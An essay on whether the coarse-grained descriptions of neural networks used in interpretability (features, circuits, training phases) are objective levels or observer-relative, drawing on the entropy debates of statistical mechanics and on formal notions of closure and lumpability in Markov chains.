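# Are the Coarse-Grained Macrostates of Neural Networks Objective Levels or Observer-Relative Descriptions?

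## Microstates, macrostates and the parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that an automatic training procedure has set, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out these numbers, but the printout explains very little. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, therefore use coarser terms, such as the concepts a network represents, the procedures it carries out, or the phases it passes through in training. Some think these terms refer to levels of organisation that a network has whether or not anyone studies it, much as an animal has organs. Others think the levels belong to the description, and that a researcher with different interests would draw them elsewhere.

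Three descriptions of the same neural network may all be accurate at once. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines InceptionV1, an image classifier that has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog. One complete description of InceptionV1 lists several million numbers. A shorter one identifies a unit that becomes active when the picture contains a dog's head at any angle. The researchers supported this reading by generating images that excite the unit as strongly as possible and by checking which photographs excite it. A third description explains how the network detects the head. Over three layers, it keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later unit responds to both. This third description adds information to the second, because the network could have used a cruder method, such as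 detecting any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

### The parts of a network

A network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A unit that computes one such sum is a neuron, and its result on a particular input, such as a picture or sentence, is its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compared the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. Someone who reverse-engineers a program has to work out which stretches of memory hold a single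 variable, and interpretability researchers have the same problem with activations.

Most language models are transformers, which have a different layout from InceptionV1. For each token (a word or a piece of one) a transformer carries a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Each layer adds something to that list. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's list separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, with a rescaling step left out, as

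$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The final stream is therefore a sum: the token's starting representation plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added along the way. Inside the MLP, one matrix of weights expands the stream into a longer list, a nonlinear function acts on each entry of that list by itself, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP neurons.

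A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a dog's head. Researchers often take it to correspond to a direction in the activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the field uses "feature" both for the property and for the internal component that represents it. Philosophers would call these the content and the vehicle of the representation. Using "feature" only for the property, and "direction" or "neuron" for the component, avoids the confusion. Features and components need not match one to one. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and his co-authors named this arrangement superposition, and researchers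 now try to undo it with auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders.

The definition of a feature already involves the observer. Olah considered defining a feature as a property of the input that people can articulate and that the network encodes as a direction, but found this too human-centred because it excludes anything people lack the concepts to understand. Counting every function of the input as a feature is too permissive, because "car or cat" would then qualify as much as "car". He leaned towards defining features as the "independent units" into which a representation decomposes, a definition that he admitted was fuzzy and that assumes such units exist.

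A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe produces some behaviour. The mirrored dog-head pathways are an example.

### Coarse-graining as a partition

The terms "microstate" and "macrostate" come from the physics of gases. A gas's microstate gives the position and momentum of every molecule. Engineers work with a few quantities, such as pressure and volume, and an enormous number of microstates share the same values of these. Together those microstates make up one macrostate. A coarse-graining is the rule $f$ that assigns each microstate to its macrostate, so two microstates $x$ and $x'$ belong together exactly when $f(x) = f(x')$. The rule therefore partitions the set of microstates into cells, with each microstate in exactly one cell.

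The cells of a partition matter more than their labels. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore give the example of an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, where measuring pressure and volume yields the same macrostates as measuring temperature and entropy. Other choices of variables produce partitions that are finer, coarser, or simply different.

A very small network works the same way. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to dog heads facing left and one that responds to dog heads facing right. Their activations are $a$ and $b$, and the network's output is $a + b$. The microstate is the pair $(a, b)$. Grouping the pairs by their sum puts (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2) into one macrostate, which one might call "dog head, strength 3". A different coarse-graining groups the pairs by which neuron is more active. It separates (3, 0) from (0, 3) but puts (3, 0) together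 with (1, 0), which has a different sum, so neither partition is a finer version of the other.

| | Gas | Two-neuron layer |
|---|---|---|
| Microstate | Position and momentum of every molecule | The pair $(a, b)$ |
| Coarse-graining | Read off pressure and volume | Add $a$ and $b$ |
| Macrostate | All arrangements with that pressure and volume | All pairs with that sum |
| Detail lost | Where each molecule is | Which way the dog faces |
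| A finer partition | Density at each place in the container | The sum, plus which neuron is more active |

This definition allows almost any rule for grouping microstates, including one that puts them all into a single cell. That rule predicts its own future perfectly, since nothing can leave the cell, but it is useless. Shalizi and Moore exclude it by requiring that macrostates keep all the available information about the observed quantities, and Zhang and Walker (2022), in *A Relational Macrostate Theory Guides Artificial Intelligence to Learn Macro*, exclude it with another information requirement. The definition also allows macrostates that sort activations by whether the seventh decimal digit of one neuron's activation is odd, though nobody would call this a level of the network.

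Coarse-grainings can also be stacked. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses such a stack to define precisely the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: what a system computes, by what algorithm, and in what physical form. Each higher level groups together cases that the level below it keeps apart. For example, many settings of the weights would carry out the left-and-right procedure, which is itself one of many procedures that would detect dog heads.

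### Three kinds of microstate

So far "the microstate of a network" has meant its activations on one input. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses the term in this sense for language models. The microstate there is the activations at one middle layer for every token so far. The macrostate is a learned summary of 128 numbers, which changes as the model writes. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu clustered these summaries for a model solving mathematics problems, the clusters corresponded to stages such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking a result. Features are also macrostates of activations, because "the dog-head unit is strongly active" is true of a vast number of activation patterns. Even the microstate involves a choice, since Ustaomeroglu and Qu used one layer and left out the others.

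The weights of the finished network are another kind of microstate. Swapping the neurons in the two-neuron layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. With ReLU neurons, so does doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out. All these settings share the macrostate "computes this function". "Contains this circuit" is also a macrostate of the weights, though usually a less sharply defined one. Finished weights do not change on their own, so a coarse description of them is not used to predict their future. It can be used to predict how the network will respond to new inputs, or what will change if someone edits a weight. Olah and colleagues propose predicting the effects of such edits as a test for claims about circuits.

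During training the weights change, so the microstate at each step is the full set of weights, together with any running averages the training algorithm keeps. Natural macroscopic quantities include the average error and the overall size of the weights. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) presents three theorems for building and assessing descriptions in which a few such quantities evolve in a space far smaller than the space of weights, and applies the theorems to a nonlinear ReLU network.

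Evidence about one of these microstates does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, a network might go through distinct phases in training and still end up with activations that do not divide neatly into features.

### Three questions about objectivity

People who ask whether a macrostate is objective or observer-relative may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can come apart.

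One question is whether it is a fact that a given coarse-graining predicts well. In the two-neuron layer, the sum predicts the output exactly. Knowing only which neuron is more active does not, because (3, 0) and (1, 0) are in the same cell but give outputs of 3 and 1. Anyone who does the arithmetic will agree. For a real network, we first have to specify what the coarse-graining should predict and on which inputs, since a summary that works on mathematics problems may fail on poems. We can then measure how well it predicts. Shalizi and Moore accept that the choice of what to observe is subjective but hold that the resulting dynamics are objective.

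It is harder to show that the network itself determines this coarse-graining rather than a rival. The full pair $(a, b)$ predicts the output just as well as the sum does, so the sum is preferable only if we also require the partition to be as coarse as possible. Shalizi and Moore show that this requirement works quite generally. Once someone has fixed the observables, there is a single coarsest refinement among those that predict as well as possible. In practice, however, Ustaomeroglu and Qu sorted their summaries into 64 clusters and then merged these into 12 groups, and both numbers were settings of the method. They report that their results hold qualitatively under nearby settings, which is reassuring but far from enough to show that the model has twelve stages of reasoning.

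*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the point to people who believe that a network implements one true algorithm. They may be right, but they still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a symmetry of the model swaps the two simplest explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

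The remaining question is whether a macrostate's standing as a level depends on anyone's purposes. The sum was the right summary of the two-neuron layer because the output was $a + b$. Suppose a later neuron also uses the difference $a - b$, perhaps to check that a neck appears on the correct side of the head. Anyone who wants to predict that neuron must then keep both numbers. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) generalizes this dependence. It treats two microstates as equivalent whenever they lead to the same predictions for a chosen observable over a chosen stretch of time, so the prediction task fixes the macroscopic description.

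An objection from Zhang and Walker arises from the same dependence. They argue that grouping states by their futures would never yield energy as a macrostate of a weight bobbing on a spring, because two states of equal energy can be at different points in the motion. This is correct if the aim is to predict position, but the method does yield energy if the aim is to predict energy, since states of equal energy then have the same future.

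Some authors conclude that every level of description depends on a purpose. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) calls a map between levels a "purpose-driven abstraction". Barez and colleagues observe that researchers can explain the same circuit as a way of routing attention or as a decomposition of matrices, depending on their priorities. But a description that depends on a purpose need not be arbitrary, just as the shortest route depends on the destination but is still a fact about the roads. Training also acted on the network's output, which may give that observable a better claim to objectivity than the rest. However, the people who built the network chose that output, and very different internal arrangements can produce it.

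The answer matters in debates about consciousness, because theories differ over which level of description consciousness depends on. Chandaria and colleagues calculated illustrative probabilities that current language models have the capacity for consciousness. These ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they divided their confidence among levels and how they interpreted the evidence. It would be strange for an experience to depend on a level that existed only relative to a researcher's interests.

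### Reading the microstate exactly

The easy explanation for describing a gas by its macrostates is that nobody can track the molecules. Shalizi and Moore estimate that specifying the microstate of a cubic centimetre of argon takes about $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits. No instrument could collect that much data. A network with 20 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ bits, or 40 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anyone with the file can read every weight without disturbing it, rerun the same input, record every activation, and overwrite any of them to see what happens. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. *Visualizing Weights* notes that even a complete wiring diagram would show which connections exist but not how strong each one is or whether it excites or inhibits.

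Limited instruments therefore cannot explain the macrostates of networks, but limited minds might, since no person can think about 20 billion numbers at once. Ustaomeroglu and Qu give another reason to go beyond the microstate: a microscopic description need not reveal how computation is organised at the level that governs behaviour. They assume that some level does govern behaviour. Someone with unlimited time and memory could work out every output from the weights without mentioning a dog, and it is not obvious that they would have missed anything. In Shalizi and Moore's account, observers begin with the variables they can observe and are interested in. Every variable in a network can be observed, so whatever is subjective in the starting point has to come from interest.

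## Whether macrostates in statistical mechanics depend on the observer

Physicists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether macrostates are objective, mostly in debates about entropy. Entropy limits how much work an engine can do, and ice melts in a warm room whether or not anyone is watching, so entropy looks like an ordinary physical quantity. But its usual microscopic definition starts from a partition of the microstates into macrostates, which people with different equipment may have good reason to draw differently.

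### Boltzmann's construction

The definition goes back to an 1877 paper by the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) lays out in steps. A gas of $N$ molecules has a phase space of $6N$ dimensions, with three position coordinates and three momentum coordinates for each molecule. A microstate is one point in this space. Boltzmann turned to the six-dimensional space of a single molecule, laid a grid over it, and recorded how many molecules fall in each grid cell: $n_1$ in the first, $n_2$ in the second, and so on. These numbers fix the macrostate, because swapping two molecules changes none of the gas's macroscopic properties. The number of ways to assign the molecules to the cells, and the entropy of the macrostate, are

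$$W = \frac{N!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots}, \qquad S = k \log W,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and the logarithm is the natural one. Equilibrium is the macrostate with the largest $W$. When physicists work in the full phase space, the volume of the macrostate's region takes the place of $W$.

A small example shows how macrostates depend on the grid. If we ignore momenta, four labelled molecules can be placed in a box divided into four quarters in a row in $4^4 = 256$ ways. One observer can count the molecules in each quarter, while another can count only those in each half. For the second observer, the macrostate "two on the left, two on the right" covers 96 of the 256 placements.

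| Molecules in each quarter | $W$ and $S$, counting by quarters | $W$ and $S$, counting by halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 2, 0 | 6, or $1.79k$ | 96, or $4.56k$ |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 24, or $3.18k$ | 96, or $4.56k$ |

If two observers watch the same molecules spread out from the first arrangement to the second, one calculates that the entropy rises by $k \log 4$ and the other calculates that it stays the same.

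Physics does not seem to supply the right grid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several attempts to justify Boltzmann's and judges none of them entirely satisfactory. His argument works only if the grid lines run parallel to the position and momentum axes, and we can't remove the grid by shrinking its cells to zero. The construction also does not take into account how the gas moves, so it would assign an equilibrium state even to a system in which nothing ever changed.

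### Jaynes and the two kinds of argon

Jaynes (1965) concluded in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* that a physical system has no entropy of its own. His example was a crystal of Rochelle salt. In one set of experiments a physicist controls its temperature and pressure, and in another its temperature, strain and electric polarisation. The two sets yield different entropy functions for the same crystal, so the crystal's entropy is undefined until someone specifies the variables. Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic" for this reason.

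His best-known illustration concerns the mixing of gases, which the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs had analysed in the 1870s. A wall divides a container into equal halves, with half a mole of gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the wall. If the gases differ, each spreads into twice its original volume and gains $\tfrac{1}{2}R\ln 2$ of entropy, where $R$ is the gas constant. The total gain is

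$$\Delta S = R \ln 2 \approx 5.8 \text{ joules per kelvin.}$$

If the two gases are the same, the gain is zero. Oddly, the gain for different gases does not depend on how different they are, so it drops abruptly to zero when the last difference disappears.

In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) imagined that argon comes in two kinds that no present-day test can tell apart. Chemists who mix them assign an entropy change of zero, and all their predictions are correct. A century later, someone discovers an element, "whifnium", that lets the second kind through but blocks the first. If an experimenter replaces the wall between the gases with a whifnium piston, the second kind passes through it while the first pushes it and does work. Another piston, made of a material that blocks only the second kind, lets the experimenter collect the rest of the work, for a total of $T\Delta S$, or about 1,700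 joules at room temperature. Predicting that work requires an entropy change of 5.8 joules per kelvin. Chemists who don't use the pistons can still assign zero and predict all their own experiments correctly.

The second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy does not decrease, seems to be violated only when someone uses a piston in front of an observer who has never heard of whifnium. This observer sees heat flow in from the surroundings and turn entirely into work, while the argon ends up apparently unchanged. Jaynes advises anyone who sees this to look for the variable they have missed. He also thought there would always be another missing variable, since the second kind of argon might itself turn out to be a mixture. If he is right, no complete list of variables exists to define a true entropy. McGlynn (2025) restates the argument for physics teachers and remarks that it seems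 largely forgotten.

### Ignorance and control

Jaynes's argument mixes two ideas, since he wrote in 1965 that $W$ measures both the experimenter's ignorance of the microstate and the experimenter's degree of control over it. The ignorance idea has attracted harsher criticism. Shalizi and Moore complain that, on this view, an ice cube melts because someone has become sufficiently ignorant of it.

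Shalizi's *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic* proves that if entropy is an observer's uncertainty about the microstate, it tends to fall with each measurement, which is the opposite of what happens. The laws of mechanics are reversible, so they carry a probability distribution forward without changing its uncertainty. When the observer takes a measurement and updates the distribution by Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence, uncertainty falls on average. Jaynes avoids this result by using only the latest measurement and choosing the most uncertain distribution compatible with it. Shalizi replies that this discards information the observer has, and that Jaynes himself kept such information when he discussed certain magnetic experiments.

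Shalizi prefers to define entropy as the logarithm of the phase-space volume compatible with the current macrostate, regardless of what anyone believes. This seems right, but entropy still depends on which macrostates we use. In the argon example, the volume compatible with "argon on both sides" is larger than the volume compatible with "first kind on the left, second kind on the right".

The idea about control has held up better. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, trace it to James Clerk Maxwell, who thought that the difference between heat and work depends on which motions a creature can control. A tiny being that could sort individual molecules, now known as Maxwell's demon, would have no use for the distinction and could violate the second law. Robertson and Prunkl answer that heat and work can both be defined from averages in quantum mechanics, without reference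 to what looks orderly to us. They add that experimenters can now manipulate single molecules, yet the maximum efficiency of engines has not changed. Many physicists explain this by Landauer's principle, which holds that resetting one bit of memory adds at least $k\ln 2$ of entropy to the surroundings, so a demon's record-keeping would also increase entropy. Some philosophers reject the principle, as Robertson and Prunkl acknowledge.

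Robertson and Prunkl also discuss the mixing example, in which Alice can separate the gases and Bob cannot. They accept that the entropy of mixing is relative to the operations available, but deny that this makes it subjective. They compare it to the time between two events in special relativity, which varies with the frame of reference, though everyone agrees on what it is in a given frame. In the same way, Bob can work out that the entropy change is $R\ln 2$ for anyone with Alice's equipment. The agents need not be human or have beliefs. On this view, thermodynamics is no less objective than mechanics, though it is less fundamental.

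I find this persuasive about entropy values, though it tells us nothing about which list of operations to start from.

### Observers as physical systems

The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, in *The Road to Maxwell's Demon* (2012), trace an observer's partition of microstates to the physical interaction between the observer and the system. Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó formalize this account in *How macrostates come about?*. The interaction allows only some joint microstates of observer and system. When a thermometer sits in a gas, for example, a given mercury level is compatible with many microstates of the gas but rules out many others. If the sets of gas microstates compatible with different levels never overlap, and together include every possible microstate of the gas, those sets are the gas's macrostates relative to the thermometer. Hemmo and Shenker regard such macrostates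 as both relative and objective, because the correlation between observer and system is a physical fact.

Two observers may have no macrostates in common. Suppose a system has three states. One observer gives the same reading for the first and second states, and another gives the same reading for the second and third. Each has a valid partition, but the only partition they share puts all three states together. Gömöri and colleagues also construct a case in which two observers always agree although neither is correlated with the system. So agreement between a mercury and an alcohol thermometer is evidence of a shared macrostate only if at least one of them responds to the gas.

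Gömöri and colleagues are sympathetic to the account, but their analysis exposes a weakness in it. The temperature, pressure and volume of an ideal gas obey the gas law whether or not anyone measures them. If no physical process could register temperature, the gas law would still hold, but temperature would not count as a macrostate on Hemmo and Shenker's definition. Hemmo and Shenker themselves stress that the rough match between the partitions made by our instruments and those in the laws is contingent. The strict definition also fits real instruments poorly, since measurements are noisy and a thermometer reads properly only after reaching equilibrium with the gas.

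### Letting the dynamics decide

If regularities hold without observers, they might be used to correct an observer's partition, as Shalizi and Moore propose. They derive a unique coarsest partition from a set of observables. Its states follow a Markov process, in which the present state carries all the information about the future that the whole past would provide. This property is closely related to closure, for which other researchers have devised formal tests.

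To construct the partition, they group together two histories of measurements, $h$ and $h'$, exactly when these give the same probabilities for future measurements:

$$h \sim h' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \Pr(\text{future} \mid h) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid h').$$

Sometimes this procedure adds a variable. The position of a particle moving at constant velocity does not predict its next position, but two successive positions do, so the procedure in effect adds velocity. It can also remove a distinction. The rod-shaped molecules of some liquid crystals behave identically when turned end to end, so a record of which end points up predicts nothing. The result also depends on the time between measurements. If a litre of gas is measured once a year, earlier readings of pressure and energy have no predictive value, and the procedure puts every microstate in one cell.

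Applying the procedure to the two kinds of argon shows that both groups of chemists were right. Without whifnium, the proportions of the two kinds don't affect any measurement, so the macrostate can leave them out. Once someone installs the piston and wants to predict its motion, the macrostate has to include the proportions.

Shalizi and Moore also offer a reason to prefer some levels to others. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, they calculate that specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 bear on its value a millisecond later, an efficiency of 0.87. The full microstate has an efficiency of 0.5 over a nanosecond. They say that a coarser description emerges from a finer one when it is more efficient. But several descriptions may pass this test. A fluid can be described by local densities or by overall averages, and Shalizi and Moore hold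 that neither description is more objective, because they answer different questions. They admit that they cannot explain why temperature is useful for almost every kind of matter. Such wide usefulness leads people to think that temperature is more than an answer to our questions.

Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, defends coarse-graining on similar grounds. She argues that the reason to discard detail is that the remaining variables then obey an equation of their own. This happens when the discarded part starts out negligible and the influence of the past fades before the remaining variables have changed much. Critics say that physicists discard detail only because their instruments are imprecise, which would make the resulting irreversible laws a product of human limitations. But more precise instruments would not make the equation for the remaining variables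 false. According to te Vrugt (2021), Robertson's criterion amounts in one standard formalism to keeping conserved quantities, such as energy, along with variables that mark a broken symmetry, such as the direction of magnetisation in a magnet. But te Vrugt points out that physicists sometimes coarse-grain for other purposes, so the criterion cannot justify every macrostate they use.

### Choosing grains by slow time scales

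Schulman and Gaveau, in *Coarse grains*, try to do without the observer's initial list of variables. They start from the microstates and the probabilities of moving between them, and put two microstates in the same grain if the system passes quickly from one to the other. One of their measures of distance is

$$D_t^2(x,y) = -\log \max\big[(R^t)_{xy},\, \epsilon\big],$$

where $(R^t)_{xy}$ is the probability of getting from $y$ to $x$ in $t$ steps and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the distance finite. Differences that persist for a long time then separate the grains, while differences that soon wash out disappear inside them.

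In one test, a particle hops at random around a ring of 50 sites. The method receives only the hopping probabilities, but the distances it computes match the layout of the ring, so it groups nearby sites together. In a model of a magnet, the same approach recovers magnetisation as a macroscopic variable. With many distinguishable particles, however, it does not recover density, because it treats swapping two distant particles as a large change.

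Schulman and Gaveau acknowledge that the analyst must still choose a time scale and, usually, the number of grains. At $t = 10$, sites more than ten steps apart on the ring can never share a grain. At $t = 1000$, all the distances lie between 3.87 and 3.96, and the whole ring may well become a single grain. Choosing a time scale is still an improvement over choosing variables, because a single number gives the analyst far less freedom than a list of variables.

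### What plays the observer in a network

Shalizi and Moore discuss cellular automata, which are grids of cells that a computer updates by a fixed rule. The person running the program knows the full microstate and the rule, but may still find it very hard to say what the grid will do or why. People who study these systems look for coarser variables with simpler behaviour. Someone who has a neural network's weights and activations on disk is in much the same position, so Jaynes's idea about ignorance does not carry over.

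The role of control carries over to neural networks more easily. In the two-neuron layer, a user who sees only the output $a + b$ cannot distinguish (3, 0) from (1, 2). A researcher who can set the first neuron to zero gets 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Like the whifnium piston, the ability to edit activations gives the distinction consequences it did not have before. The user's coarser description remains correct for everything the user can do.

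A probe is closer to a thermometer. It is a small model that researchers train to read some property off the activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. Its readings always partition the activations, because they are computed from them. But the network may not use the distinction, just as a thermometer's markings need not match a partition that appears in any law. Agreement among interpreters is not enough either. Two language models that label a neuron the same way might be making the same guess, as in the case where two observers match each other but neither tracks the system.

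The best candidate for an observer that no researcher chose is a later part of the network itself. A later neuron that computes $a + b$ responds identically to all pairs $(a, b)$ with the same sum, so it has macrostates in Hemmo and Shenker's sense, whether or not anyone studies the network. Another neuron that computes $a - b$ has different macrostates, and if $a$ and $b$ can vary freely, the two neurons share no partition except the trivial one. Many components of a large transformer read from the same residual stream, so treating parts of the network as observers does not yield a single set of macrostates.

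Jaynes thought that a gas such as argon would always have further variables to discover, whereas the list of a network's weights and activations is complete. Anyone who has that list can work out which states a given user, probe or later layer would distinguish, much as Bob can work out the entropy change for Alice. But the list gives no reason to prefer any of these coarser partitions over the others.

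Entropy transfers less well to neural networks. Mechanics preserves volume in phase space, which gives physicists a natural way to measure the size of a macrostate. A layer of ReLU neurons does not preserve volume, since it sends every negative sum to zero. One could instead measure how often each set of activations occurs, but that frequency depends on which inputs people give the network.

Defining macrostates by slow time scales also needs some adaptation for neural networks. Schulman and Gaveau apply the same transition probabilities repeatedly, while a single pass through a network uses different weights at each layer and soon ends. Text generation fits better because the model runs again for every token. The language of a text usually persists for hundreds of tokens, while its grammatical position changes with almost every word, so a rule based on slowness would tend to keep the language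 and average over the grammatical position. Someone would still have to choose how far ahead to look, such as ten tokens or ten thousand.

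## When a coarse description follows laws of its own

Some coarse descriptions contain enough information to predict their own future states without information about the microstate. Many scientists treat this property, called closure, as the mark of a genuine level. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, divides nature into strata, each with its own entities and laws, and counts a stratum as well defined if it is closed. Closure has exact definitions, so we can calculate whether a given grouping of microstates is closed. But too many groupings are closed for closure alone to identify the genuine levels, and the best-known way of ranking groupings reintroduces a choice by the analyst.

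### Lumpability

The simplest case is a Markov chain, a system that jumps at random among a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on where it is now. Here is a chain with four states. Each row lists the probabilities of moving from one state to states 1, 2, 3 and 4:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0 & 0.2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

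A grouping of the states is lumpable if all the microstates in a cell have the same total probability of moving to each cell. In symbols, for any two states $x$ and $x'$ in the same cell, and for every cell $C$,

$$\sum_{y \in C} P(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} P(y \mid x').$$

Suppose we put states 1 and 2 in a cell called A, and states 3 and 4 in a cell called B. State 1 moves to A with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and state 2 does so with probability 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. States 3 and 4 both move to A with probability 0.3. The cells therefore form a Markov chain of their own, which stays in A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.7. Someone who knows only that the system is in A can calculate that it will be in A two steps later with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, and knowing the exact state would give the same answer. States 1 and 2 still differ, since only state 1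 can jump to state 4, but this difference never affects the sequence of As and Bs.

Grouping state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4 fails the test:

| From state | Chance of moving to {1, 2} | Chance of moving to {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

States 1 and 3 would have to agree in the last column, and so would states 2 and 4. An analyst could still use an average, such as 0.55 for the cell {1, 3}. But the correct average depends on how often the chain is in state 1 rather than state 3, so starting the chain differently would change the supposed law.

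There are fifteen ways to partition four states, and only three of them are lumpable for this chain. One groups the states into A and B. The other two, which keep all the states apart or put them all into one cell, are lumpable for every chain. Closure alone is therefore not enough to pick out a level, because at least these two extremes always satisfy it.

Closure is rarer for groupings between the extremes. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) work out the case of three states $a$, $b$ and $c$, with six free transition probabilities, in *Software in the natural world*. Grouping $a$ with $b$ closes only if $a$ and $b$ have exactly the same chance of moving to $c$. Probabilities picked at random would almost never meet this condition, so we learn something about the system when an intermediate grouping closes.

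Trained networks are also unlikely to satisfy such equations exactly, so approximate closure matters more in practice. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, compute the macrostate in two ways, first by letting the microstate evolve and then coarse-graining it, and second by coarse-graining the microstate and then applying the macroscopic law. They measure the failure of closure by the largest gap between the two results. For the failed grouping above, a macroscopic law that uses 0.55 for {1, 3} and 0.45 for {2, 4} is off by at most 0.05 for the next step. Whether that is close enough depends on a tolerance that somebody has to set.

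The definition needs a small change for a single pass through a network, because each layer has its own set of states and may need its own grouping. In the two-neuron layer, for example, grouping the pairs by their sum satisfies closure because the sum alone determines the output. Causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, requires closure to hold under interventions too. Researchers can also test closure for the weights as they change during training.

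### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues explain closure by comparing a macroscopic level to software. When a computer runs the command `c = a + b`, the value of `c` depends on the values of `a` and `b` but not on the condition of individual transistors. The researchers define three ways a macroscopic process can be self-contained in this sense. In their definitions, $X$ is the microscopic process and $Z$ is the coarse-grained one.

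Informational closure concerns prediction. It holds if the past of $Z$ gives as much information about the future of $Z$ as the past of $X$ does:

$$I(\text{past of } Z;\ \text{future of } Z) = I(\text{past of } X;\ \text{future of } Z).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable provides about another. The left side cannot exceed the right, because the past of $X$ determines the past of $Z$.

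To determine whether $Z$ is causally closed, Rosas and colleagues group together all pasts that give the same predictions, following the method that Shalizi and Moore used for macrostates. They do this twice, both times predicting the future of $Z$. Grouping the macroscopic pasts gives what they call the ε-machine of $Z$, and grouping the microscopic pasts gives its υ-machine. If the states of the two machines match one to one, $Z$ is causally closed, because every microscopic difference that affects its future already shows up at the macroscopic level.

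Computational closure holds if merging states of the ε-machine of $X$, which predicts the whole microscopic future, yields the ε-machine of $Z$. In the four-state chain, the microscopic machine has four states because all four rows differ. Merging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives the two-state machine for A and B, so this grouping is computationally closed as well as informationally and causally closed.

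Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. When the macrostate depends only on the present microstate, these also imply computational closure. The reverse does not hold, as another four-state chain demonstrates:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Again let A contain states 1 and 2, and let B contain states 3 and 4. If the chain is equally likely to start in each state, the sequence of As and Bs has the same statistics as fair coin tosses. The best macroscopic model of coin tosses has a single state, and merging all the states of the microscopic machine also gives a single state, so the grouping is computationally closed. But the microstate determines the next letter, because states 1 and 3 always lead to A and states 2 and 4 always lead to B. Knowing it therefore gives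 one bit of information about the next letter, even though the whole history of letters gives none. Computational closure thus doesn't guarantee that the microscopic details are irrelevant.

Rosas and colleagues point out that causal closure supports claims about interventions only if $X$ includes everything relevant. This limitation is serious for brains and economies, where much goes unobserved, but it matters less for an artificial network, whose activations researchers can record in full.

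Even non-trivial closure often holds at several levels of the same system. In one of Rosas and colleagues' examples, a walker moves at random over a network of nodes that form tightly knit communities. All links inside communities have the same strength, and all links between communities share a weaker one. The walker's current community is a closed description, and so is the size of that community, because communities of equal size behave alike. The node, the community and the community's size form a nested series, and closure gives no reason to call any one of them the level at which the process really happens.

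Some groupings satisfy informational closure for uninteresting reasons. If part of a system is pure noise, neither its own past nor anything else helps predict its future, so it is closed. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy is closed and would count as a separate level. Rosas and colleagues deal with both problems by comparing machines instead of groupings. The noise has the same one-state machine as the single cell, and the two copies have the same machine as each other.

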